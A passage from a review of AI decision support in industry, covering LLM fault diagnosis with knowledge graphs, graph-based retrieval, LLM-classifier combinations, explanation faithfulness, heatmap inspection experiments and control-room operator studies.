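The tests do not show what the language model contributed, because Ouarrad and colleagues do not report how often the list was right before the model received it. In one published example, the engine-speed signal had an abnormality score of 20.0 and the next highest signal had 4.5. The fault was in the engine speed, so simply picking the most abnormal signal would have found it. The tests also covered only one kind of fault, a signal scaled up or down, and only one fault occurred at a time. Given the same evidence, the weakest model got 80% of the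 engine windows right and the best two got 90%, so the language model step can lose information as well as add it.

The causal ranking in *CausalTrace*, the system tested on a model-rocket line, averaged 94% precision over its top three suggestions, compared with 44% for a ranking by simple correlation. This supports causal ranking but provides little evidence about language models, because fixed formulas produce the ranking.

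The other comparison removed the plant's knowledge graph and ontology from the question-answering part. The word overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.91 to 0.56, where 1 is complete overlap. This is a large drop in a direct test of answers with and without a graph. But a system that can copy the ontology's vocabulary will score well on word overlap even if its reasoning is no better, and the researchers did not report a diagnosis score for the stripped-down version.

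Operators can ask *CausalTrace* how reliable a causal link is. The software estimates the link many times on resampled data and computes a stability score of 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated strength. A link whose strength averages zero with a σ of 0.1 scores 0.91, although even its sign is uncertain. The published scale describes anything above 0.9 as "very strong and stable", so a language model that repeated this description would mislead the operator even though it reported the stored facts accurately.

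### What the graph adds to documents

Plants already have manuals and maintenance reports, and a language model can search those without a graph. The common method cuts the documents into passages, computes an embedding for each, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question.

*SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a graph at Bosch, for maintenance staff on a production line. In one example, a station keeps producing bad welds after someone has replaced the electrodes. A text search tends to return instructions for replacing electrodes, because the question mentions them. The actual cause is a cylinder that stops a gripper from tightening, which shifts the welding position.

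In their system, a language model splits the question into fields such as station, component, error code and description of the problem. Software compares these with the same fields of every past maintenance event in the graph. Experts set the weights, with 0.40 for the description, 0.15 each for component and error code, and 0.10 for each of the others. A second stage, called reranking, uses two other ways of comparing the question with the text of the best candidates and reorders them. The researchers tested 26 questions for which experts had identified the right source document:

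| Version | Right document first | Right document in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Text search with reranking | 16 | 24 |
| Graph matching without reranking | 18 | 25 |
| Graph matching with reranking | 25 | 26 |

Experts also marked the written answers to 23 of the questions, and the marks rose from 44.9% of the maximum with text search to 84.1% with the full system. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the graph. Graph matching alone placed the right document first only two more times than text search did, and most of the gain came with the reranking. The matching also compares the fields of one record at a time and does not follow chains of causes, so a well-kept database table with the same fields might do as well.

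The system has since run for eight months and answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 were wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. Nobody checked the answers that users did not flag. The true error rate is probably higher, since the experts had withheld about a sixth of the marks in the trial, and a technician with a stopped machine may ignore a bad answer instead of flagging it.

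The flags are still useful for maintaining the graph. The plant's IT staff track which stations attract questions that the graph cannot answer, and they add records for those stations first. This takes less work than modeling everything in advance.

The benefit of a graph also depends on the question. In tests on aviation maintenance records, *KEO* (2025) found that graph retrieval gave better answers to questions about the records as a whole, while ordinary passage retrieval was better for questions about what action to take. An operator in the middle of an upset mostly needs to know what action to take. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compared nine ways of retrieving information, with and without graphs, and found that retrieving more did not improve the answers in proportion. Scores for finding the right document, like those in the table above, may therefore overstate how much the answers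 improve.

### Whether a stronger language model would be enough

If language models keep improving, one might be able to diagnose faults from the readings without a graph or a specialised model. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) tried this on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, giving a language model a written description of the plant, a list of 15 possible causes and the six tags that contributed most to an alarm. GPT-4o included the true cause in its top three suggestions for seven of the 11 detected faults, and o1-preview, which has stronger reasoning, did so for nine.

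Both models missed two faults, one of which was a random variation in the temperature of a feed stream. None of the six tags measured that temperature directly. GPT-4o gave a vague account that left one tag unexplained. The stronger model wrote that the reaction was gradually slowing down and used this to explain all six deviations, which made its wrong answer more convincing.

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 simulated runs of the same plant. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. The models received a numerical summary of the 52 variables and a reference text describing the variables, the subsystems and the possible faults. Their average accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 83.3% for a simple statistical classifier trained on 300 runs.

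Kim then gave the language models the classifier's diagnosis as well, to see whether the combination would beat both. It scored 77.4%, better than the language models alone but 5.9 percentage points worse than the classifier alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). The two sources often erred on different runs, and always choosing the right one would have scored 92.8%, but the language models failed to use this complementary knowledge.

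Across all seven models, only the classifier was right in 295 cases, and only the language model was right in 99. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong in each group and what happened when Kim changed the instructions.

| What the language model received | Final accuracy | Classifier's correct diagnosis not used (of 295) | Own correct diagnosis lost (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and the classifier's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
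| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| The same, with its own earlier diagnosis added | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |

The models' main error was ignoring good advice, and each attempt to make them more careful made this worse. Individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the 15 corrections it was offered and kept all 15 of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but kept only 3 of 12 correct answers. Switching from one model to the other would change how a plant's assistant treats alarms.

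With a higher reasoning setting, four of the models improved by 5.2 points on their own but by only 2.2 points in combination with the classifier. The combinations still averaged 4.2 points below the better single source. With so few models and runs, neither the 2.2-point gain nor the 4.2-point gap is clearly different from zero.

The set-up may explain some of the result. The prompt stated that the classifier's diagnosis was not physical evidence, which may have led the models to give it less weight. Kim also chose a classifier that disagreed with the language models often enough to study, so the gap to 92.8% could be smaller with another one. The study did not include a knowledge graph. The reference text contained some of what a plant graph would hold, but explicit causal links might have helped the models choose which source to rely on.

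A plant that already has a tested classifier should therefore not let a language model overrule it without evidence that the two together do better than the classifier alone. The simplest arrangement is to show the classifier's output unchanged and use the language model only to answer questions about it. The work is divided similarly in the power plants, where fixed software collects the evidence and the language model explains it.

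### When the answer is about the predictive model

In the screw-placement system, the language model answers questions such as "why did the model predict a failed placement?" using Shapley values stored in the graph. Its answer is faithful to the predictive model only if those values are faithful, the search retrieves the right ones, and the language model repeats them correctly. If engineers retrain the predictive model and nobody updates the graph, the answer will explain the old model.

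Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how reliably language models repeat Shapley values. They gave five models the three largest Shapley values for each of 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education, and had the models write explanations for the people affected. They then checked whether the models correctly described each input as pushing the prediction up or down. The best model was right 99% of the time and the worst 71%.

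Most of the mistakes were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. In 86% of the cases where a model got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. One small model did this for 37 of 39 employees whose one to five years of work experience had helped them. It generated the explanation that longer experience shows commitment, which sounds sensible but contradicts the values it had received.

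The data did not come from industry, but the same mistake could happen on a plant. Suppose a reactor's agitator is running slightly slowly, and the predictive model has lowered its estimate of the risk because of it. A language model trained on a lot of chemical engineering text may well list slow stirring among the reasons for the alarm. An operator would find that explanation reasonable and send someone to the agitator. An engineer would not see that the predictive model had treated slow stirring as lowering the risk, which was a sign that it had learned something wrong.

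Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from the finished text and compares them with the original table. If they differ, the software sends the text back with corrections. Such a checker may itself use a language model and make mistakes, though Van den Bulck and colleagues found their version fully correct on 94 of 100 texts they checked by hand. For a short list of tags, a fixed template is safer still, because it can produce sentences such as "Low coolant flow raised the predicted risk by 0.30" without a language model.

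These checks don't cover the causal part of an answer. A system with both Shapley values and plant facts in its graph may write that "the coolant flow is low because V-102 is sticking, which led the model to predict an off-specification batch", although the model may have had no information about the valve. Here too, the answer could list the model's inputs and the likely causes in the plant on separate lines.

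## What inspection experiments show about explanations

Some of the most controlled evidence on whether explanations help industrial workers comes from experiments on visual quality inspection, in which workers look at products and reject the faulty ones. None of these experiments used a knowledge graph. Their explanations highlighted the area of an image that led to the AI's decision, whereas a path in a knowledge graph gives a cause in words.

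Findings about how people treat a reason when they have seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice can carry over from inspection to process control. A highlight on an image and a path through a knowledge graph both direct attention to one place, such as a corner of a circuit board or valve V-102, which may be the wrong one. The size of the effects probably does not carry over, because an inspector has the evidence in the picture, while the state of a plant changes as the operator looks at it. Only studies with operators can measure the effect in a control room.

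### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, uses "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. The review points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well even if they can't tell good advice from bad. An average score does not show this, so researchers need to score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

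Suppose an inspector judges 100 products with an AI that is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The table shows made-up counts of the inspector's correct decisions.

| What the inspector sees | AI right (80 products) | AI wrong (20 products) | All 100 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score only | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| AI score and explanation | 76 | 10 | 86 |

The explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 86. The inspector rejects correct advice 12 fewer times but accepts ten of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of four. If accepting a mistake does more than twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the explanation does more harm than good.

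The average also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a change in raw material made the AI wrong about 40 products and the inspector reacted at the same rates, the score would stay at 80 without the explanation but fall to 77 with it, just when the inspector's own judgement mattered most.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. Such studies would not produce the figures in the middle columns of the table. Those figures are needed even when a study reports a gain in appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not make people measurably better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 37.7% of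 the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter method, in which people decide alone, see the advice and then decide again. It counts only the cases where the first decision and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

| First decision | AI advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
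|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

The method leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. People also have to make two decisions per product, which takes time and may make them more careful than they would be at work.

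Ratings of trust are a different kind of measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text from a language model to a heatmap of a circuit board and measured how well people felt they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. The text included figures from an earlier experiment showing that heatmaps improved inspectors' accuracy. Those figures could raise trust whether or not the heatmap on the screen marked a real defect.

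### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran the earlier experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021 and reported it in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited the workers available on one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per image, to judge the same 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which were defective.

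The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. They randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and the others to see it with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the board seemed to deviate from a faultless one. Both groups also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

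The final sample of 48 workers, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience, made 9,600 assessments. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It suits this task because a worker who approved every board would be correct on 86% of them but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | AI score only | AI score and heatmap | AI alone |
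|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers took about five seconds per image with or without it. The heatmap improved their decisions both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

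The evidence is much weaker for the cases where the AI was wrong than for those where it was right. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards, and that 22 workers had the plain score and 26 had the heatmap. The workers with the plain score therefore faced a wrong verdict 110 times and accepted it 15 times, while those with the heatmap accepted it four times out of 130. That is a real difference between the groups, but it rests on the same five mistakes, and five others might have been easier or harder to spot.

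Most of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer of the AI's correct verdicts. With the plain score, a worker wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of 195 boards, compared with about three with the heatmap. The number of AI mistakes that workers accepted fell by only about half a board per worker. Workers with the plain score did worse than the AI alone. With the heatmap, the average worker roughly matched the AI, although 73.1% of workers beat it.

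The workers made no judgement before they saw the score, so a worker who noticed a missing component without looking at the score counted as overruling the AI. Part of the heatmap's benefit may have come from showing workers where to look, as any pointer would, rather than from explaining the score.

Senoner now runs EthonAI, an industrial AI company, and so has a commercial interest in the result. The advance registration limits how much that interest could have shaped the analysis. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in the test than in the workers' normal work.

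In a parallel experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those with heatmaps had higher balanced accuracy than those without (83.8% against 79.1%) but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes (50.8% against 57.7%).

### Misplaced highlights on chocolate

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, deliberately included cases where the AI is right but the highlight is in the wrong place, which the Siemens results do not cover. In each of two laboratory experiments, 30 people from a university participant pool looked for a small fault in pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, a message stated whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. People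 had five seconds to decide.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set how often it failed and in what way. About 70% of its outputs were fully correct. The rest were split equally among missed faults, false alarms and misplaced highlights, in which the mould had a fault but the box marked an intact bar elsewhere. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some easy to see, and the second used only the hardest to see, a fracture.

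| Case | Share of trials | Errors in experiment 1, without and with boxes | Errors in experiment 2, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault correctly reported and marked | 46.7% | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Fault correctly reported, box misplaced | 10% | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Fault missed by the AI | 10% | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Intact mould correctly reported | 23.3% | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |
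| False alarm | 10% | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes made people faster and more accurate. In the second experiment, the average decision time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. But those averages depend on the mix of cases. If the five cases are weighted equally, the error rate was 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them, which is almost no accuracy benefit.

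A misplaced box made people reject a correct verdict. They checked the marked bar, saw that it was intact and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking in the second experiment supports this account. With a misplaced box, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds with no box, and they looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%.

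The same habit works well on a false alarm, where the marked bar is intact because there is no fault. In the second experiment, people with boxes dismissed false alarms a second faster than people without them and made no more errors. However, a false alarm looks the same as a misplaced highlight until the person finds the fault somewhere else. The two were equally common in these experiments, so people could not tell from an intact bar inside the box which one they were seeing.

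Müller and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI's explanations and so followed its verdicts too little. The study found little sign of the usual overreliance, in which people blindly accept the AI's verdicts. In the second experiment, people made about as many errors when the AI correctly reported a fault but put the box in the wrong place (54.1%) as when it missed the fault altogether (50.9%).

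The same thing could happen in the reactor. Suppose the model correctly raises an alarm when the coolant valve sticks, but the explanation points to the agitator. An operator who finds the agitator running normally may dismiss the alarm as false. Attribution methods often rank the wrong tag first, so this could be common.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against a large benefit. In the second experiment, among faulty moulds that the AI reported, a correct box reduced the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced box increased it by 24.8. At those rates, the boxes would do more harm than good only if over 55% of them were misplaced, and people would probably learn to ignore them well before the share got that high.

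The setting was artificial. Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than on most production lines, and the participants were not inspectors. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and centred each on one bar, whereas real heatmaps are often blurred or spread over several areas. Real moulds can also contain several faults. Müller and colleagues mention another study in which a few people stopped searching after seeing one highlighted fault and so could miss the others.

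### Judgements without a right answer

Inspectors often have to decide whether a blemish is bad enough to matter. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed people pictures of faulty chocolate bars and asked them whether to keep or discard each bar and how severe its fault was. In half of the trials, a heatmap showed the areas that had led an AI to judge the chocolate faulty.

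The heatmaps had no effect on average. However, people shown a heatmap discarded more chocolate when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and less when it was smaller but more noticeable. A plausible reason is that people judged severity partly by the size of the coloured area, which would make a large faint fault look worse and a small obvious one look milder. The bias appeared only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image.

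Researchers cannot score decisions about borderline products as right or wrong, because reasonable inspectors may disagree. They can still compare decisions about the same product with and without the explanation, as this experiment did. A factory could do the same with a sample of its own borderline products, and should compare each kind of fault separately, since opposite shifts can cancel out in the total. Making the unmarked image easy to see beside the heatmap seems to be a simple remedy for the bias.

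### Why the results differ

Mixed results are common in this field. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of image highlights, 47 of which compared them with no explanation. In at least some conditions, about 55% of these 47 found a benefit, 30% a cost and 70% no effect. Many studies reported more than one of these outcomes. When people had to judge the image itself, highlights usually helped only when the AI was right. The choice of highlighting method made surprisingly little difference.

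There is only weak evidence that expertise explains the gap between the Siemens workers and the chocolate participants. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, and the heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, not far below the workers' 7.7. The gain in defects found was almost the same, at 11.3 points against 11.0. The radiologists had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had heatmaps.

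Explanation quality accounts for more of the difference between the results. The Siemens AI was wrong about 2.5% of the boards, while the simulated chocolate system gave a wrong verdict or a misplaced box in 30% of trials. Senoner and colleagues do not report how often a heatmap marked the wrong part of a defective board, so their experiment may have contained few such cases or none. Together, the experiments show that good explanations help and bad ones can harm, so a factory needs to know how good its own explanations are.

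According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly present heatmaps that seem to mark the right region, without testing whether the marked pixels drive the model's prediction. A heatmap that reliably marks defects can help an inspector even if the model relied on something else. But in the chocolate experiments, misplaced boxes represented a correct verdict with an unfaithful explanation, and they led people to the wrong decision in about a tenth of the cases where they appeared in the first experiment and a quarter in the second.

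The most important difference for a plant is probably whether a person can check the explanation by eye. On a circuit board, the worker can compare the spot marked by the heatmap with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. On an X-ray, looking at the marked area may not settle whether a shadow is a lesion, so a wrong heatmap can make a doubtful shadow more convincing. The chocolate task was in between. People could check the marked bar quickly, but checking the other 80 within five seconds was hard, and they cut that check short.

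Some explanations take far longer to check than others. In *Augmented intelligence*, Senoner and Feuerriegel describe a semiconductor factory where process experts used explanations of an AI model to look for the causes of quality losses, and had to design experiments to confirm each cause. Losses fell by more than half, but the article mentions no comparison group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed.

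Paths in a knowledge graph differ in how easily an operator can check them. An operator can check "V-102 is sticking" in seconds if the screen shows the valve's measured position beside its setting. A path that ends at a fouled cooling jacket can't be checked this way, because nobody can see inside the jacket during a run. The inspection results suggest that the first path would help the operator catch the system's mistakes, while the operator would accept or reject the second largely on how plausible it sounds.

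## What studies with control-room operators show

A research group based mainly in Turin and Dublin measured how AI advice affects people running the formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier from a simulated control room. Most participants were chemical engineering students acting as operators. The setting was much closer to a control room than an inspection task is, but the students did not have the experience of working operators.

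The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Two of the three scenarios concern the methanol tank, where nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure as the pump draws methanol out. If too little nitrogen comes in, the pressure falls, air can enter and the tank may implode. In the first scenario, the automatic nitrogen control fails, and the operator has to set the flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start. The third scenario, the cooling-water failure described earlier, is the only one with an alarm flood.

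### An adviser that weighs actions against costs

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the decision aid. Its core is an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with two additions: the actions an operator can take, and the cost of each possible outcome. For each action *a*, the software calculates an expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid e)$$

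Here *e* is the current set of readings, *h*ⱼ is one possible state of the plant, and *U* is the value of taking action *a* in that state, with costs counted as negative. The software recommends the action with the highest total.

In the invented reactor, the Bayesian network gave a 27% chance that a valve was sticking when the coolant flow was low. Suppose opening a bypass costs $500 and saves the batch, while waiting costs $10,000 if the valve is sticking and nothing if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is 0.27 × $10,000 = $2,700, so the software recommends the bypass even though the valve is probably fine. It would recommend waiting only if the chance were below 5%. An operator who saw only the 27% could think the advice was a mistake, so a full explanation has to include both the suspected cause and the cost of each option.

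The software detects faults by looking for readings that do not belong together:

$$\mathrm{conf}(e) = \log \frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_n)}{P(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)}$$

A positive value means the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose the nitrogen control is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The top of the fraction is 0.045 and the bottom is 0.01, so the measure is positive and the software raises a fault. It then looks for a cause that would explain the odd combination, such as a failed control valve.

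This first diagnosis can be wrong. In the second scenario, the software initially identifies the control valve as the cause. When the conflict persists at the next check ten seconds later, it identifies the main nitrogen supply instead and recommends the backup.

The diagram forecasts the plant's state in ten one-minute steps. Mietkiewicz and colleagues filled most of its probability tables from the plant's physical equations, so they did not need years of fault records. But they judged a model of the whole plant infeasible and built a smaller one for only the third scenario.

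The diagram is readable but can recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A black-box neural network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation), then proposes an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the diagram's range, the screen shows only the range.

Participants saw a suggestion box with the suspected fault, the possible consequence and a short list of steps. The box did not show the diagram, so participants could not follow a path from the fault to the falling pressure.

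### Four groups, each with one more kind of support

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, set out the full design. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23:

| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | On paper | No |
| Prioritised alarms | Yes | On paper | No |
| Digital procedures | Yes | On screen | No |
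| AI advice | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The volunteers were 25 years old on average. Most were master's students at the Politecnico di Torino, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. After about an hour of training, they took the three scenarios, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each. Everyone went from the easiest to the hardest, so tiredness and practice may explain part of any difference between scenarios.

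Each group had one more feature than the previous one, so comparing the last two groups separates the effect of the AI advice from that of digital procedures and coloured alarms. The suggestion box always contained both the advice and the reason for it, so the comparison cannot distinguish their effects.

The researchers measured four things that are easy to run together:

| What they wanted to know | How they measured it | Who supplied the data |
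|---|---|---|
| Whether people liked the support | Ratings of how helpful the alarms and procedures were | All four groups |
| Whether people understood the situation | Questions during each scenario and self-ratings after it | All four groups |
| Whether people trusted the AI | Ratings at the end of the experiment | AI group only |
| Whether people acted correctly | Simulator records of actions and of the plant's state | All four groups |

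### Faster action, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people from the digital-procedures group with 21 from the AI group. The table gives the average time in seconds from the start of the fault to the first control action and to the corrective action the procedure required.

| Scenario | First action, without AI | First action, with AI | Corrective action, without AI | Corrective action, with AI |
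|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling water fails | 190 | 117 | – | – |

The third scenario has no comparable corrective action, because only a worker out in the plant can make the repair. In both tank scenarios, people with AI advice made their first move about three minutes sooner, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the third scenario could be due to chance (p = 0.14), as could the difference in corrective action in the first scenario (p = 0.07).

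Much of the gain probably came from earlier notice, because the aid can detect a fault before the pressure alarm sounds. In the first scenario, people without the aid first acted after 276 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds, as one would expect if they were all waiting for the same alarm. With the aid, the standard deviation was 131 seconds, larger than that group's average, so many people must have acted almost at once while a few took several minutes. A much simpler rule, such as "warn if the nitrogen control is on automatic and the flow is low", might have given the same notice without a network or a recommendation, but no group in the experiment used such a rule.

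The researchers also graded overall performance, and the AI group did better in the tank scenarios but no better in the third scenario (p = 1.00). The fastest quarter of recoveries were graded "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor", so half of the participants would be graded "poor" even if everyone had saved the tank.

A plant manager would care more about the plant's final state, which Amazu and colleagues rank from 1 for a safe plant to 5 for an imploded tank or an overheated reactor. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) averaged these outcomes over the scenarios and found them nearly the same for the same two groups. The AI group set off fewer alarms and opened fewer displays, so its members had an easier time, but the extra time did not noticeably change how the scenarios ended.

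The AI aid's advice was least useful in the alarm flood. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's control settings became less accurate in that scenario and that the group rated its workload higher than in the others. The aid's recommended cooling temperature rose and fell continually, so operators following it by hand had to keep adjusting the setting while alarms filled the screen. The researchers suggest either letting the software make these adjustments itself or leaving them entirely to the operator. Their accuracy score compares each setting with a fixed value from the written procedure, so an operator who followed the aid's changing advice exactly can also score poorly.

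### Digital procedures on their own

Digital procedures seem to have helped little. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* (Amazu, McGrory and colleagues, 2024) compared the 23 people who had coloured alarms and paper procedures with the 23 who had the same procedures on screen. The paper group rated its procedures slightly more helpful in all three scenarios, for example 4.57 against 4.15 out of 5 in the second. It also tended to answer questions about the state of the plant slightly better. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the data do not support the study's conclusion that paper procedures are preferable for simpler tasks.

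The digital version of the procedures only added a menu to the paper version, so participants still had to find the procedure for each alarm by plant section and tag. Twice, a participant opened the procedure for the high-pressure alarm, PAH01, when the low-pressure alarm, PAL01, had sounded. The two names differ by one letter and appeared in black on red. Linking each alarm directly to its procedure would prevent this error, and a knowledge graph could store each link as a single triple.

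Colouring the alarms had a clearer effect. Participants without colours rated the help they got in telling important alarms from minor ones between 2.2 and 2.8, while the other groups rated it between 3.6 and 4.4. Observers also saw the baseline group choose alarms by trial and error and react more slowly. A plant that introduced coloured alarms and an AI adviser together could easily credit the adviser with an improvement that came from the colours.

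### Workload

After each scenario, participants rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the digital-procedures group and the AI group in the overall score or on five of the scales. Only frustration was lower with AI advice (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test), and with seven comparisons, one such difference could well arise by chance. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that the aid can reduce cognitive workload, partly because the AI group had a lower heart rate, a difference that was itself borderline significant.

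*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the physiological data from 41 participants, adjusting for each person's pupil size before the first critical alarm. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group (p = 0.003). The AI group's pulse rate was also lower in all three scenarios, by seven to nine beats a minute, but this difference was not significant after adjustment, and neither were the differences in skin temperature and skin conductance.

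The pupil result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The analysis treated about 90 measurements as independent, although they came from at most 41 people measured in up to three scenarios each, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. Pupils also shrink in bright light. The AI group spent much of its time looking at a suggestion box that the other group did not have, and the analysis did not adjust for the brightness of what people looked at.

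Even a real drop in effort could be good or bad. An operator may be working less because the aid has done the tedious part, or because they have stopped thinking about the plant.

### Awareness of the situation

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. To measure it, the researchers had participants rate their own awareness after each scenario. While the scenario was running, observers also asked them which alarm to check first, why an alarm had sounded, and what the action just taken would change, and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

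Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people with AI advice scored significantly lower on the first and third questions and on the three combined, although self-ratings did not differ between the groups. If the drop is real, the participants did not notice it, so a plant that only asked its operators how well they understood the situation would miss it.

Part of the drop may come from the method. The published list of questions words the first two differently for the AI group. For example, "What is the AI decision support system about?" replaces the question about which alarm to check. Observers also asked this group the first question as early as the second minute, because the advice came early, and asked the other groups at around the sixth. People with about four minutes less to look at a developing fault will naturally know less about it.

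This can't explain the result for the third question, which was worded the same for everyone and came after the participant had acted. People who had followed the AI's advice were worse at predicting what their own action would do. They resemble the operator in Strobhar's story who could say only that the controller had cut the feed.

Abbas and colleagues analysed nearly the same people and also found lower awareness in the AI group, although their abstract reports the opposite. Within that group, participants who followed the aid's suggested values more closely tended to score higher on the observers' questions. Following good advice closely may teach people about the plant, or participants who already understood the plant may have found the advice easier to follow.

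Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators use the aid when they lack the time to work through a procedure, and follow the ordinary procedure otherwise. They also propose a "what if" display showing the likely consequences of following the advice. This looks feasible because the influence diagram already forecasts ten minutes ahead. A plot of the tank pressure with and without the recommended action would address the third question directly.

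### How people used the advice

Members of the AI group behaved very differently from one another, which the group averages do not show. According to observers' notes collected in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), many participants preferred the digital procedures to the AI's suggestions, and several did not notice the suggestions at first. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure.

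Participants who tried to follow both the suggestion box and the written procedure had the most trouble. The box gave a short version of steps that the procedure set out in full, and participants sometimes thought the two conflicted. When that happened, they performed worse and stopped using the AI. An operator in a real plant would face the same difficulty if a path from a knowledge graph pointed to one cause and the written procedure began by checking another. Generating the suggestions and the procedure from the same graph, as Vyas and colleagues did with their table and operator texts, would remove some of these conflicts.

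Participants were often unsure whether an action had worked, and some gave up on a correct recommendation too early. They needed to know how long to wait and what reading to expect, for example that the pressure should begin to recover within two minutes. Knowing the reason for the recommendation would not help much with this. Some of the procedures also did not specify how long to wait after an adjustment.

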